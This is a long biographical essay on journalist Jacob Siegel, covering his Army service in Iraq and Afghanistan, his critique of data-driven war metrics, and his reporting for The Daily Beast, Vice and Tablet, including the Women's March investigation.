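# Jacob Siegel: from Army intelligence officer to Tablet editor

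## What did Jacob Siegel do in the Army?

Jacob Siegel is an American journalist and an editor at Tablet, an online magazine of Jewish and American affairs. He served as an officer in the Army National Guard, deploying to Iraq in 2006 and 2007 and to Afghanistan in 2012, and took up journalism the year after he came home. Most of the interest in him comes from a long 2023 Tablet essay on the campaign against disinformation and the 2026 book that grew out of it, *The Information State*. A review of the book in Compact called the essay the most extensive account to date of how state agencies, technology companies, nonprofits and media outlets had joined that campaign, and singled out its attention to the campaign's military roots. Siegel also traces his thinking to the military. Asked about the book's origins on the Ralph Bunche Institute's *How is the State Surveilling and Manipulating us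 These Days?*, a 2026 podcast, he pointed to his months as an intelligence officer in western Afghanistan. His Army service therefore matters for judging his later work, and most of what is known about it comes from Siegel himself.

### From Ground Zero to Iraq

On September 11, 2001, Siegel was a 20-year-old student at Boston University. He went home to New York within days, according to *Transcript*, the edited text of his podcast interview with the journalist Tara Henley (2026). His brother was already volunteering at the World Trade Center site. Police and soldiers had closed off the area, so Siegel started at a supply point near Union Square. After a couple of days, he and another volunteer sneaked through the cordon on a delivery truck and began working at a church that had become a depot for firefighters and volunteers, where people slept in the pews.

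The reason Siegel puts first for enlisting is that other Americans his age were going to fight and he could not see why he should be exempt. He also wanted to test himself, was patriotic, and wanted to avenge the attack. He was in his forties when he gave this account of himself at 20. The closest thing to an earlier account is a 2013 interview on NPR's *Fresh Air*, in WUSF's *In 'Fire And Forget,' Vets Turned Writers Tell Their War Stories*, where he said that wanting to carry a gun had almost nothing to do with his decision to enlist.

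NPR reported that Siegel joined the New York National Guard not long after the attacks and was a captain by November 2013. Guard members serve part-time and train under their state's governor until the president calls them up for federal duty, which is why Siegel had two long deployments with civilian years between them. "Enlisting" ordinarily means joining as a common soldier, so he must have earned a commission at some point. The podcast Hidden Forces, introducing *The Information State*, describes him as an officer in both wars, so he would have been commissioned before the end of the Iraq tour. Siegel says little about the years from 2002 to 2005.

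He spent almost 15 months in Iraq. When he arrived in 2006, Sunni and Shia militias were fighting a civil war that American troops had failed to stop. President George W. Bush responded in January 2007 with the "surge", sending more than 20,000 additional troops, most of them to Baghdad, with orders to protect the population by living among it. The Nation's *Across the Great Divide*, a review of a book about one battalion in the surge, described the surge as a last-ditch counterinsurgency mission. Violence fell afterwards, but how much of the decline the surge caused is still disputed, and a later article in The Nation called its success a myth.

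Neither NPR nor Henley gives Siegel's rank, unit or duties in Iraq. The author note in the bookseller Better Read's listing for *The Information State* adds only that he was there during the surge. On *Fresh Air*, he talked about a fear of objects, of having to see "a rock for a rock and an IED for an IED" (an IED is a homemade bomb, often planted by a road), and about a mental discipline he found exhausting. He listed his kit as a radio, grenades, a first aid pouch and a gun. These details suggest, but don't establish, that he regularly left the base.

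In the five years between serving in the two wars, Siegel spent some time on active duty in training posts and attended several Army schools. One was Ranger School, a punishing course of about two months in leading small units on patrol. He also sold real estate and worked in construction. By his own account he was drifting during these years, when he found a free writing workshop for veterans.

### Western Afghanistan, 2012

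By then the Afghan war had had its own surge. President Barack Obama sent 17,000 more troops soon after taking office and approved another 30,000 at the end of 2009, for a total of around 100,000. They were supposed to take the Taliban's strongholds and weaken the group enough for Afghan forces to handle the rest. As the surge ended, the mission changed to "train-and-assist". American units would train the Afghan army and police, hand over one area after another to them, and leave. The west of the country was to be among the first. Siegel told the Ralph Bunche Institute that his was the last conventional American combat unit there, meaning the last outside the special operations forces.

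Sources differ on the dates of this tour. NPR gave 2011 to 2012. In *Data-Driven Defeat* (American Affairs, summer 2020), Siegel wrote that his battalion arrived in spring 2012 and that he was home that fall, after the Army cut the deployment short. Two New York National Guard press releases from 2012 suggest how both accounts might be right. *New York Army National Guard soldiers back in United States* reports that the 2nd Battalion, 108th Infantry, part of a force that mobilized in January 2012, went to Afghanistan in April and began arriving back at a base in Mississippi on September 12. *Central NY soldiers return home from Afghan deployment* mentions a 10-month absence. Ten months before late September is November 2011, which doesn't quite fit a January mobilization but might explain NPR's date if some soldiers left home early to train.

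This battalion is also the most likely to have been Siegel's. It was a New York infantry unit assigned to improve the Afghan forces' ability to secure Highway One from Herat City to Nimroz province, in the west. It carried out 577 combat missions over the summer. But the Guard's releases don't mention Siegel, and he doesn't name his battalion in the essay or in either 2026 interview.

In a photo caption in *Brooklyn leader to command historic New York National Guard infantry company*, Colonel Richard Goldenberg (2017) describes a Captain Jacob Siegel giving up command of Company A, 1st Battalion, 69th Infantry, in March 2017. According to an announcement on DVIDS, the military's media service, soldiers of the 69th were to deploy in 2012 as individuals alongside the rest of the brigade, so a man from that regiment could well have served with the 108th. The captain's name, rank and state match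 the journalist's, but nothing in the caption connects the two. If they are the same person, Siegel commanded an infantry company while working as a reporter, and intelligence was one posting in an otherwise infantry career.

Siegel described himself to the Ralph Bunche Institute as "a battalion intelligence officer". That phrase usually refers to the head of a battalion's intelligence section, although an assistant could use it too. An intelligence officer in an infantry battalion serves on the commander's staff. The officer pulls together reports from patrols, drones, intercepted communications and local contacts, works out who the enemy is and what he is likely to do next, and briefs the commander before missions.

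The evidence that Siegel was an intelligence officer in Afghanistan is his own word, which has been consistent. The evidence that he was one in Iraq is much weaker. The magazine Reason called him an intelligence officer in both wars when it introduced him in 2023, but Henley said that he served "at times as an intelligence officer", and Siegel used the term to her only about Afghanistan. The author note for his book doesn't mention intelligence. It is safest to say that he was an officer in both wars and an intelligence officer in Afghanistan.

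### The tools and the missing soldiers

Siegel says his battalion had far more surveillance equipment than a battalion normally gets because it was the last of its kind in the region. He recalls huge databases, drones, sensors and software from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis systems to armies and intelligence agencies. The software let an analyst search many databases at once and see the links between people, places and events on one screen. *The Technological Republic*, a book by Palantir's chief executive, says the military used the software in Afghanistan in 2012 to predict where roadside bombs would be. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the book says the software's keenest supporters were in the special forces, who needed to gather background information quickly before a mission.

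Siegel calls the software awesome but complains that it did nothing to defeat the Taliban or create a working civil society. On the podcast Other Life, he described Palantir's graphics as seductive and misleading, and spoke of a "paradox of information", in which systems that look all-powerful keep failing to produce the political results expected of them. The two accounts are compatible, since a program can help a patrol avoid a bomb without giving anyone a reason for the patrol to be on that road. Winning a war is also a lot to expect of a database, and Siegel's stronger point is about the commanders and officials who expected something close to that.

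He saw the trouble most clearly in the Afghan units. He told Henley that at any given time, half the men his battalion was supposed to train would not show up. The plan assumed that an independent Afghan force could take over, and reports of progress continued, but in his view no such force existed apart from the Americans who paid for and supplied it.

His memory of when he understood this has shifted a little. In the 2026 interview he said he realized it soon after arriving, because it was "right there on the surface". In the 2020 essay he wrote that he was confused for months, until orders came to find equipment that other units had left behind and pack it for shipment home. He concluded only then that the generals' targets for the Afghan forces were aspirational, that the Afghans would never meet them, and that the Americans were leaving anyway. Both accounts could be true, since noticing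 empty ranks is easier than working out what one's own side is doing. He flew home believing that the war was in its last days, but it went on for nearly nine more years.

### "Data-Driven Defeat"

Eight years after the tour, Siegel drew on this experience in the American Affairs essay to argue why the war was still going on. He begins with the lack of a definite goal. In 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote to his staff that American troops would never get out unless there was "something going on" to provide the stability they needed to leave. Siegel reads this as a way of avoiding strategy. Stability in Afghanistan had no clear end point, and Washington measured it partly by how far Afghan government and society had come to resemble American models.

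Leaders who have not decided what winning means can't tell whether they are winning, so they look for numbers. Rumsfeld complained in 2003 that the government lacked metrics to know whether it was winning or losing the war on terror. Siegel counters that the government lacked a theory of winning, which more data could not supply.

Obama then kept the old test of success, the internal condition of Afghanistan, but added deadlines for withdrawal and promised "clear metrics to measure progress". Officials therefore needed good figures by a certain date. The third step in the essay's argument, and its center, is that the metrics were "better for signifying progress than for measuring it". Siegel says digital tools made things worse because anyone in an operations center could call up heat maps of thousands of things that nobody understood. He compares this with Vietnam, where the Army counted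 enemy dead in a war that was supposedly about winning people over.

His evidence comes largely from the Afghanistan Papers, interviews with officials that a government watchdog, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, had conducted in private. The Washington Post sued to obtain the interviews and published them in December 2019. A National Security Council official recalled constant pressure from the White House and the Pentagon for figures to show that the surge of 2009 to 2011 was working, despite hard evidence that it wasn't. Colonel Bob Crowley, a counterinsurgency adviser, said that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible" and that the surveys were totally unreliable. General Douglas Lute admitted that the Americans had lacked a basic understanding of Afghanistan.

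These are damaging statements from people in a position to know, and they support the third step well but the first two less. Officials under pressure to look successful will distort figures even when the goal is clear, so the distortion alone doesn't show that a missing goal caused it. Siegel goes further and blames the outlook of an American ruling class that trusted management and information to solve every problem. A handful of interviews can illustrate that claim but not establish it, and near the end he offers a simpler explanation, that the war burdened most Americans so little that no president had to stop it.

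He wanted the United States to choose aims tied to its own security and to accept some instability in order to leave. He also predicted that some special operations troops would stay for the foreseeable future whatever deal was signed. That prediction was wrong, because they left in August 2021, but the Afghan army's collapse as they left supported his judgment of it.

A few months before Siegel's essay, *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of the Measurement Revolution for National Security* (Bueno de Mesquita, Collins and colleagues, 2020) drew a different lesson from the same interviews, though it agrees with much of his diagnosis. It reports that the military collected enormous amounts of data in Afghanistan, but that the data rarely informed strategy, benchmarks kept changing, and leaders often interpreted the numbers to fit the message they wanted to send. It quotes a former official who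 had tried counting troops trained, violence and territory held, and found that none of these gave an accurate picture.

Their remedy is to teach leaders to reason from evidence. In one of their examples, commanders in Iraq sent small-scale aid to the most troubled of the country's 104 districts, so districts with more aid projects had more insurgent violence and the aid looked harmful. When researchers compared each district with itself from month to month, increases in aid coincided with decreases in violence. In another example, American airports installed metal detectors in the early 1970s. Hijackings fell from almost 20 a quarter to fewer than 10, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose by nearly as much. Whether the policy worked depends on whether the mission was to stop hijackings or to stop terrorism.

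Siegel's essay doesn't quite say that data is useless in war, and it allows that surveys and data points can answer questions with clear parameters. The aid study is a problem for anyone who reads the essay as making the stronger claim, but the airport example supports Siegel. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tell leaders to ask whether they have measured the mission correctly, which works only if somebody has decided what the mission is. None of their cases involves better analysis changing the strategy of a war.

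Siegel's best evidence, that half the Afghan soldiers failed to appear, does not fit neatly with either position. It is also a statistic, and a more accurate one than the number of troops trained. Collecting it required neither Palantir nor a statistics course, but a commander who reported it in earnest would have been admitting that the plan for leaving Afghanistan did not work.

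## How did Siegel become a journalist?

Siegel wanted to write fiction. Journalism was the family business, and he told Henley that this may have been why it felt unnatural to him. He got into print through the NYU Veterans Writing Workshop, a free program he had found between deployments. The former ambassador Jean Kennedy Smith founded the workshop, and NYU creative writing fellows teach it. NYU Alumni Magazine described a group of 18 men and women who met for two hours a week and wrote about combat and coming home.

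Siegel met Phil Klay at the workshop in 2008. Klay, a Marine veteran of Iraq, won the National Book Award for his short stories six years later, and Siegel interviewed him for The Daily Beast's *The Veteran Who Took Home the National Book Award* (2014). In his introduction to the interview, Siegel wrote that he and Klay had edited the anthology *Fire and Forget* (2013) with Roy Scranton, Matt Gallagher and Perry O'Brien, three other veterans from the workshop. The publisher's listing credits only Gallagher and Scranton as editors, while NPR credited Scranton and Siegel. The most likely explanation is that all five shared the work and two took the formal credit.

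Siegel's story, "Smile, There Are IEDs Everywhere", opens the book. Three veterans from different backgrounds reunite in New York for a night of heavy drinking, which, according to a review in the Talbot Spy, shows how hard they are finding civilian life. A Goodreads reader quoted its line that war stories are almost never about war "unless they're told by someone who was never there." The Massachusetts Review's *Why You Need to Read FIRE AND FORGET* identified how poorly civilians understand veterans as the anthology's most pervasive theme, starting with Siegel's story.

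Siegel made a similar complaint on NPR's *Fresh Air* in November 2013, when he had a paid job editing war stories for a news website. In the interview, posted on WUSF's site, he said the media constantly wanted tales of heroism and stories that used soldiers as pawns in political arguments. He said soldiers suspected that audiences only wanted entertainment or support for their opinions, so telling outsiders a war story felt like "selling it rather than sharing it."

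### The Hero Project

By his own account, Siegel turned to journalism because he needed work that could support him. He was in his early thirties, and none of his jobs had amounted to a career. His brother worked at The Daily Beast, a news site that the magazine editor Tina Brown had founded, and got him an interview. The site hired him to edit The Hero Project, a section on veterans and the military that accompanied an event on the same subject.

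The event was meant to make money. Siegel told Henley that news sites were losing their old income and had begun to hold conferences for sponsors. These sponsors often worked in the field under discussion, he said, and nobody worried much about the conflict of interest. The sponsors of the first summit partly fit this description. The Daily Beast's *The Hero Summit* (2012) lists Jeep, IBM, the cosmetics company Mary Kay and USAA, which sells insurance and banking to military families.

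One of Siegel's early articles, *The Latest Greatest Generation* (2013), covers a panel at the second summit that October. It introduces Representative Tulsi Gabbard, a former Army medic, a badly wounded Iraq veteran who taught martial arts, and an AT&T executive who had served in the Gulf War. The executive praised veterans' leadership and loyalty, and Siegel added that smart companies look for such qualities. He tells a good story about the wounded man, whose old police department wouldn't take him back because it assumed he would crack up, but much of the rest reads like copy for the event. Yet a month later Siegel went on NPR to complain about the appetite for heroism. He now calls the job "a strange fit" and says he soon moved into general reporting.

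### Baghdad, summer 2014

The Islamic State, or ISIS, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. In *A Veteran's Iraq Dismay* (2014), a video The Daily Beast posted on June 12, Siegel spoke about the group's advance as someone who had fought in Iraq. A month later he was reporting from Baghdad. His exclusive *Baghdad's Shia Militia Plans for War on ISIS* (2014) was about a commander in the Mahdi Army. The militia had fought American troops and had just renamed itself the Peace Brigades.

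The Daily Beast's *The Brewing Battle for Baghdad*, a longer dispatch dated August 3, 2014, is the best of his early reporting. On July 14, Siegel had dinner with Sheikh Raad al-Khafaji, a former Mahdi Army leader who had sent an estimated 5,000 volunteers to the government's forces. The sheikh kept insisting that his men were "army, not militia". When Siegel got a minute alone with two young recruits, one took out his phone and played a video of himself and his friends beating a blindfolded prisoner and grinding salt into his wounds.

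Siegel thought he had caught something the sheikh wanted to hide. Then he learned that the recruit had shown another reporter the same video. The sheikh seemed to keep the young man on hand for journalists, and the apparent slip "may have been the most orchestrated moment of the night." Siegel guessed that the militia wanted ISIS supporters to know what it could do, but he admitted that he never clearly understood the intended message.

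He told readers that he based the dispatch on about a dozen meetings in two weeks. The only two people he met who supported the government were sheikhs, the most powerful men he talked to. He explained that ISIS probably couldn't overrun the capital, but that it aimed to provoke revenge killings of Sunnis by bombing Shia neighborhoods, so that Sunnis would turn to it for protection. The government's reliance on Shia militias made that revenge more likely, even if nobody else could have held the front.

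### How the protests became a beat

Siegel told Henley that when large protests began in American cities in 2013 and 2014, he covered them "more or less on my own", without an assignment, until they became his beat. Nobody else has confirmed that his coverage began this way. By December 2014, when a grand jury declined to indict the New York policeman who had put Eric Garner in a fatal chokehold, Siegel was covering the protests with a team. In *Eric Garner Protests*, Siegel, Haglage and colleagues (2014) followed thousands of marchers from Foley Square in lower Manhattan. The article includes Siegel's tweets from the square and describes a crowd with no obvious leaders, where a person standing still could hear four different chants.

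Some marchers at another protest, on December 13, chanted for "dead cops". A week later a gunman killed two New York police officers in their car, and it became urgent to find out who had chanted. Siegel tried to do so in The Daily Beast's *The Monsters Who Screamed for Dead Cops* (2014). A video shot from a roof at night showed no faces, but the man who filmed it saw a banner reading "No Cops No Prisons". Siegel found the banner on Instagram with the hashtag #turnuptheanger. Its first use on Twitter led to a Facebook page of the Trayvon Martin Organizing Committee, named after the Black teenager whom a neighborhood watch volunteer, George Zimmerman, had shot dead in Florida in 2012. The Facebook invitation had gone to 1,900 people, and 356 said they had attended.

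Siegel's case was circumstantial, because a shared hashtag doesn't prove who shouted what, but it held up well. BuzzFeed News' *Protester Who Chanted For Dead Cops Says They Didn't Mean It* quoted a participant in the chant who was affiliated with the committee. The same article describes the committee as a loose collective with no leaders or formal membership, so The Daily Beast's summary made it sound more organized than it was by calling it a "single group." Martin's parents issued a statement condemning the use of their son's name, which Siegel reported the next day in The Daily Beast's *Trayvon Martin's Family Rejects Dead Cops Marchers* (2014).

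### Dylann Roof and 4chan

On June 17, 2015, Dylann Roof, a 21-year-old white man, murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Within two weeks, Siegel published at least three articles about the online side of the case. The first covered racists celebrating the murders on Reddit. For The Daily Beast's *How Twitter Sleuths Found Dylann Roof's Manifesto* (2015), he interviewed two pseudonymous writers who had found Roof's website before the press did. One noticed that a domain was registered in Roof's name and asked on Twitter whether anyone would pay $49 to see the records. The other, a self-described communist, paid and found a site with dozens of photographs and a racist manifesto.

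The Daily Beast's *Dylann Roof, 4chan, and the New Online Racism*, from June 29, is much more ambitious. 4chan is an anonymous message board, founded in 2003, whose users enjoyed "trolling", or playing cruel pranks to outrage people. In 2008 some of them began a campaign against the Church of Scientology and split off to become Anonymous, a leaderless movement of hackers and activists. Journalists and academics were fascinated by Anonymous and took it for the political future of trolling. Siegel argued that they had overlooked a racist far right that grew up among the trolls who stayed behind. The people who used racial slurs there said they had started as taboo-breaking jokes, but later arrivals didn't care whether that was true.

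Siegel read threads on 4chan's politics board, including one from June 22 that asked users what had made them racist. He interviewed a white nationalist blogger, a former 4chan regular who had helped start Anonymous, and a researcher at the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups. His best evidence came from Andrew Anglin, who ran a neo-Nazi site called The Daily Stormer and ignored his requests for an interview. Anglin had written that "we brought 4chan over to our side long ago" and that Reddit was the next target. As a propagandist, Anglin had reason to exaggerate, but the researcher also said that white nationalists were getting their material from 4chan.

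Siegel's article was early and largely correct about where the online far right was coming from, but its link to Roof himself is weaker. Siegel wrote that whole passages of the manifesto had first appeared on The Daily Stormer. *Dylann Roof May Have Been A Regular Commenter At Neo-Nazi Website* (2015) reported that when the center ran the text through plagiarism software, the software marked only 2 percent as unoriginal. The key match was 18 words long. Siegel also gave the commenter's name as aryanblood88, while the Los Angeles Times' *Dylann Roof's manifesto resembles comments on neo-Nazi website, analysis finds* (2015) has AryanBlood1488. The organization Roof cited in the manifesto, the Council of Conservative Citizens, long predated 4chan. Siegel half conceded the point, writing that if the culture of 4chan had not shaped Roof directly, he had still "moved in the world it helped create."

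In 2026, on Hidden Forces, Siegel recalled coming home from Afghanistan in 2012 to find digital swarms and Anonymous reshaping American culture. Nothing he is known to have published in 2012 or 2013 mentions this, and his work in 2013 was about veterans. The best available check on his memory is the 2015 article, which also treats 2012 as a turning point, but because of the Martin case, which spread on Twitter, inspired a protest movement and, by Roof's own account, "awakened" him. Siegel dated the great age of the troll to about 2010, and Anonymous to 2008. He may well have felt in 2012 that the country had changed while he was away, but the evidence from the time shows only that he was writing about online crowds by the end of 2014 and had a theory of them by the following summer.

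### From staff reporter to freelancer

Siegel covered national security, protest politics and digital culture at The Daily Beast from 2013 to 2015, according to *Welcoming Jacob Siegel*, Tablet's notice of his later appointment there. His articles kept appearing on The Daily Beast's site after 2015, and his biography for an April 2018 event still called him a Daily Beast reporter on the *Jacob Siegel* page of Georgetown University's Lannan Center.

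Siegel probably left a staff job at The Daily Beast in the second half of 2015 and sold the site an occasional article afterwards. Its *Jacob Siegel* page lists at least four pieces from the second half of June 2015, one from that November, then none until two in September 2016 and another that December. Vice's *Jacob Siegel* page, which lists half a dozen articles on war and politics, calls him "formerly a reporter at the Daily Beast". The Georgetown biography was probably out of date, since even The Daily Beast's page still describes him as a reporter today.

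One of the freelance pieces was *The Origin of Julian Assange's War on Hillary Clinton*, which The Daily Beast published on September 7, 2016. That July, Assange's organization WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, had released nearly 20,000 stolen emails from the Democratic National Committee, and Assange was promising more. Siegel used the public record to trace the conflict back to 2010, when Assange suggested that Clinton resign as secretary of state. In 2014 Assange joined the internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom in trying to sway New Zealand's election with a well-timed leak about surveillance. That December, Dotcom tweeted that he would be Clinton's "worst nightmare", and in May 2015 he told Bloomberg that the nightmare would more likely be Assange, who "has information".

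Siegel thought Dotcom's tweet now looked like an insider's tip. It can't have been a tip about the July emails, because they dated from January 2015 onwards. The tweet is better evidence of a grudge than of a plan. The article's larger point still holds because Assange's hostility to Clinton and his interest in elections were both on record, and WikiLeaks began releasing her campaign chairman's emails on October 7. Siegel wrote that American officials and private experts had pointed to Russia's likely role in the hack. He also wrote that the Clinton campaign was trying to amplify the Russian connection and that the emails raised serious questions about her staff and her party.

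After Donald Trump's victory, journalists argued over whether to use "alt-right", the far-right movement's name for itself. The news site ThinkProgress replaced it with terms like "white nationalist", and the Associated Press told its writers to define it whenever they used it. In *The Alt-Right Is a Movement Distinct From White Supremacism* (The Daily Beast, December 2, 2016), Siegel objected to replacing the name. He agreed that the movement was white supremacist but thought the older label hid what was new about it. He argued that the alt-right distrusted democracy, drew on a secular tradition unlike the Protestantism of the Ku Klux Klan, and cared a great deal about popular culture. He thought reporters who missed this would misjudge how the movement might seek influence under Trump.

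The disagreement with the Associated Press was small, because a writer who defines a term each time can include all of those features in the definition. Siegel also warned, more broadly, that attempts by "elite media institutions to arbitrate political debates can backfire." He said the past year had shown this but gave no example.

He wrote about online fighting again in August 2017, after a driver killed a counter-protester at a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. In Vice's *The Alt-Right and Antifa Are Waging a New Kind of Internet Warfare*, he argued that intelligence and surveillance powers once reserved for armies and spies were now available to anyone with a fast internet connection. His opening example was an anti-Trump art project by the actor Shia LaBeouf and two collaborators, which 4chan users located by studying passing aircraft and the positions of stars in its public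 video. By comparing footage frame by frame, 4chan users also appear to have been the first to identify a masked man who hit people with a bicycle lock at a rally in Berkeley. Antifa, the militant anti-fascist left, used similar methods to name people who had marched in Charlottesville.

Siegel took his framework from the military theorist John Robb, whom he interviewed along with the strategist Peter Singer. Robb's term "open-source insurgency" describes many small groups with no common command that use cheap technology and global networks to fight much larger opponents. Siegel noted that in America the groups were mostly fighting one another.

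Siegel's examples support a narrower claim than the one he made. They involve people analyzing pictures that others had already made public, much as he had traced a banner through Instagram in 2014. Nobody on 4chan had the drones, sensors and databases that his battalion had in Afghanistan. Siegel also reported that amateurs on both sides had accused innocent people.

Near the end, he wrote that the American government had "faltered at enforcing order in digital spaces" and that unelected technology companies were taking its place. His example was Cloudflare, a network company that had just stopped serving a prominent neo-Nazi site, and whose chief executive acknowledged the danger of leaving such decisions to private businesses. In 2017, Siegel thought technology companies were gaining power over speech because the government was too weak online, but his 2023 essay would describe the two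 as partners.

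## What has Siegel done at Tablet?

Siegel was already writing for Tablet as a freelancer when he covered the alt-right and antifa for Vice in 2017. Alana Newhouse, a former culture editor of the Jewish newspaper The Forward, founded Tablet in June 2009 with support from the Nextbook foundation. It replaced a Jewish literary journal, also called Nextbook, and focused more on news. Tablet publishes journalism, criticism, fiction and recipes, and has had a monthly print edition since 2025, according to Posen Library's *Tablet Magazine*.

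Wikipedia's *Tablet (magazine)* calls Tablet a conservative magazine and notes that Jewish organizations have described it as conservative or center-right. The Nation (2025), writing from the left, looked at the advertisements in the first print issue. The back cover promoted Anduril, a defense contractor that received early money from the investor Peter Thiel. Other advertisers included the University of Austin, which the former Tablet writer Bari Weiss helped start. Advertisements are weak evidence of what a magazine's writers think. Siegel, for example, had spent years complaining about American officials' faith in military technology.

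Georgetown's page on Siegel lists two of his freelance articles for Tablet. "The Alt-Right's Jewish Godfather", from the fall of 2016, was about the political theorist Paul Gottfried, and "Digital Fascism" followed in October 2017. He had already covered the same subject at The Daily Beast.

### Editor of The Scroll

Siegel most likely became editor of The Scroll, Tablet's news blog, in September or early October 2018. In an undated notice, Newhouse wrote that he was joining "this month" and mentioned his podcast, which began in April 2018. An article from that December already calls him the Scroll editor. Newhouse also wrote in Tablet that it was the season of joy, "for Jews at least", which sounds like a reference to Sukkot, the autumn festival that Jewish prayers call the season of our joy. Sukkot fell in late September that year.

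The Scroll later became a daily afternoon newsletter. Siegel is sometimes called its founding editor, which can only be true of the newsletter, because the blog existed before he arrived. *The Scroll*, Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, lists 874 issues on the publishing platform Substack, the last dated May 30, 2025. At five issues a week, that is a little under three and a half years, so the Substack edition probably began around the end of 2021.

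Its slogan was "We read the Internet all day so you don't have to." Issues led with an item called "The Big Story". Four of the last five free issues had headlines about Iran, Hamas or the murder of two Israeli embassy employees in Washington. These late issues are a poor guide to what Siegel chose in the early days, and even then he did not work alone. According to Tablet's *Clayton Fox* page, Fox wrote the newsletter alongside Sean Cooper and Siegel, but the page does not specify who did what.

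Park MacDougald has since taken over, and the Federalist Society's *Park MacDougald* page lists him as editor and senior writer at The Scroll. On June 1, 2025, Tablet put the newsletter behind a paywall and moved it from Substack to its own website. A subscription also included the new print magazine.

### The Women's March investigation

Siegel's most consequential reporting for Tablet, published within months of his appointment, was about the Women's March. The march drew roughly four million people across the United States on January 21, 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Four co-chairs, Tamika Mallory, Carmen Perez, Linda Sarsour and the fashion designer Bob Bland, became its public face. By early 2018 they were facing criticism because Mallory had attended a speech by Louis Farrakhan, the antisemitic leader of the Nation of Islam, a Black religious movement.

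Siegel investigated the organization with Leah McSweeney, a Penthouse columnist and podcast host. Tablet had published their article, *Is the Women's March Melting Down?*, by December 10, 2018, when the blog Hot Air discussed it. The article appeared six weeks after a gunman murdered 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh.

The article opens with the organizers' first meeting, on a hotel rooftop in New York on November 12, 2016. Perez and Mallory allegedly told the others that Jews bore a special collective responsibility for exploiting Black and brown people. They also allegedly said that Jews had been leaders of the American slave trade, a claim the Nation of Islam had popularized. Six of the seven women present would not talk openly about the meeting, so McSweeney and Siegel relied on unnamed people with knowledge of it. The slave trade claim came from "a close secondhand source." Mallory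 and Bland denied that anyone had said such things.

A second allegation had a better source. Evvie Harmon, one of the march's early organizers, said on the record that Mallory and Perez had berated Vanessa Wruble, a Jewish organizer, at a meeting at Mallory's apartment at the end of January 2017, and told her that "your people hold all the wealth." Wruble declined to comment, but other sources confirmed that she left the organization soon afterwards.

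The third allegation was that members of the Nation of Islam had worked as the co-chairs' guards and drivers. Mercy Morganfield, a former spokeswoman for the march, said that Bland had told her so in a secret phone call, which Bland denied making. Two unnamed sources supported Morganfield. McSweeney and Siegel also cited a photograph that Sarsour had posted on Facebook in 2015, showing men in suits and bow ties, with the caption "FOI Brothers, security for the movement." FOI stands for Fruit of Islam, the Nation's security wing. The photograph predates the Women's March, so it shows a connection with Sarsour and her earlier circle rather than a contract with the march. The march organization replied that it had no financial ties to the Nation and did not ask contractors about their religion.

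The financial part of the article is the weakest. Its biggest question was why the Women's March reported revenue of $2,533,074 for 2017 when its campaigns on CrowdRise, a fundraising site, had brought in $3,131,071. But the CrowdRise total included donations up to December 2018, some of them to a campaign against Brett Kavanaugh, whom Trump nominated to the Supreme Court in July 2018. Some of the money for the first march also probably arrived in 2016, or went to The Gathering for Justice, the nonprofit that handled the march's early finances and whose revenue rose from $167,021 in 2016 to more than $1.8 million in 2017. The figures could be consistent with something improper, but comparing one year's revenue with two years of donations can't show it.

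The writers had better support for their complaint that the finances were hard to follow. Mallory's salary of $70,570, for example, did not include $19,100 that she received from The Gathering for Justice. They acknowledged that this was not an exorbitant sum. Morganfield said she had asked for the accounts at least 15 times.

Part of the article returns to the Eric Garner protests of December 2014, which Siegel had covered for The Daily Beast. At the time, his team described a crowd without obvious leaders. Four years later, he and McSweeney described how Justice League NYC, an initiative of The Gathering for Justice, had used bullhorns, matching shirts and social media to lead the chants. They argued that a small, competent group can direct a much larger crowd. Perez, Mallory and Sarsour all came from that network, so the same argument explained how a few people had come to represent a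 march that thousands had organized.

McSweeney and Siegel gave the co-chairs a fair amount of room to answer. They interviewed Mallory and Bland by phone for half an hour, sent detailed questions and quoted the replies at length. On December 12, Tablet corrected a sum of money, the date of Wruble's departure and the list of local chapters that had broken away. It had also misstated how many of the women at the first meeting it had contacted. Tablet then reached the last of them, Cassady Fendlay, and reported that her description aligned with the article's, though it did not quote her.

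Stronger support came later that month from a New York Times article, republished by Pulse Uganda as *Women's March Roiled by Accusations of Anti-Semitism*. Wruble, now speaking on the record, said that at the first meeting Mallory and Perez had told her Jews played a large role in the slave trade and the prison industry. She said she went home and searched Google to check whether this was true. Perez said, "It never happened." But she and Mallory acknowledged that the group had discussed the role of Jewish women. That is hard to reconcile with Mallory's earlier statement to Tablet that there had been no particular conversation about Jewish women or any other group.

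The Times also obtained an internal document saying it was "likely" that some Nation of Islam members had provided security at the organization's events, because private security firms employed many of them. The document does not show that the organization hired the Nation itself, which Mallory denied.

The Nation's *A Vital, Vulnerable Conversation With the Leaders of the Women's March* drew on interviews with Wruble and all four co-chairs, and on some of their emails. Its reporter believed Wruble but still found the story hard to settle. The central allegation therefore depends mainly on Wruble's account, which several unnamed people support and Mallory, Perez and Bland deny. The allegation is probably true in substance, but nobody has established exactly what was said.

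### Did the article remove the co-chairs?

Bland, Mallory and Sarsour left the Women's March board on July 15, 2019, seven months after Tablet's investigation appeared, and a common account is that the investigation forced them out. Lang (2019), in *Women's March cutting ties with three original board members accused of anti-Semitism*, reported the change for The Washington Post that September and described the three as "dogged by accusations" of antisemitism, infighting and financial mismanagement. Sixteen new members joined the board, three of them Jewish women.

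The organization, however, said in JTA's *Linda Sarsour, Tamika Mallory and Bob Bland are no longer on Women's March Board* that the three women's terms had expired and that it had not cut ties with them. NewsOne obtained the by-laws, which set two-year terms, and reported that the Post had amended its story. Bland told Lang that the outgoing leaders had long planned the change.

The other three co-chairs could leave that summer because their terms had expired, but that does not explain why they left and Perez stayed. All four had been on the interim board announced in March 2017, so Perez's term had probably expired too. Her staying also weakens the theory that Tablet's article forced the others out, since she was one of the two women accused of making the remarks about Jews, and Bland and Sarsour were not.

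The pressure on them had also begun well before the article. The Forward's *Sarsour, Other Leaders Accused Of Anti-Semitism Leave Women's March* traces the calls for resignations to March 2018. Teresa Shook, whose Facebook page had started the march, publicly asked all four to step down that November. McSweeney and Siegel reported both the earlier complaints and Shook's demand, so their article is good evidence that they did not start the revolt.

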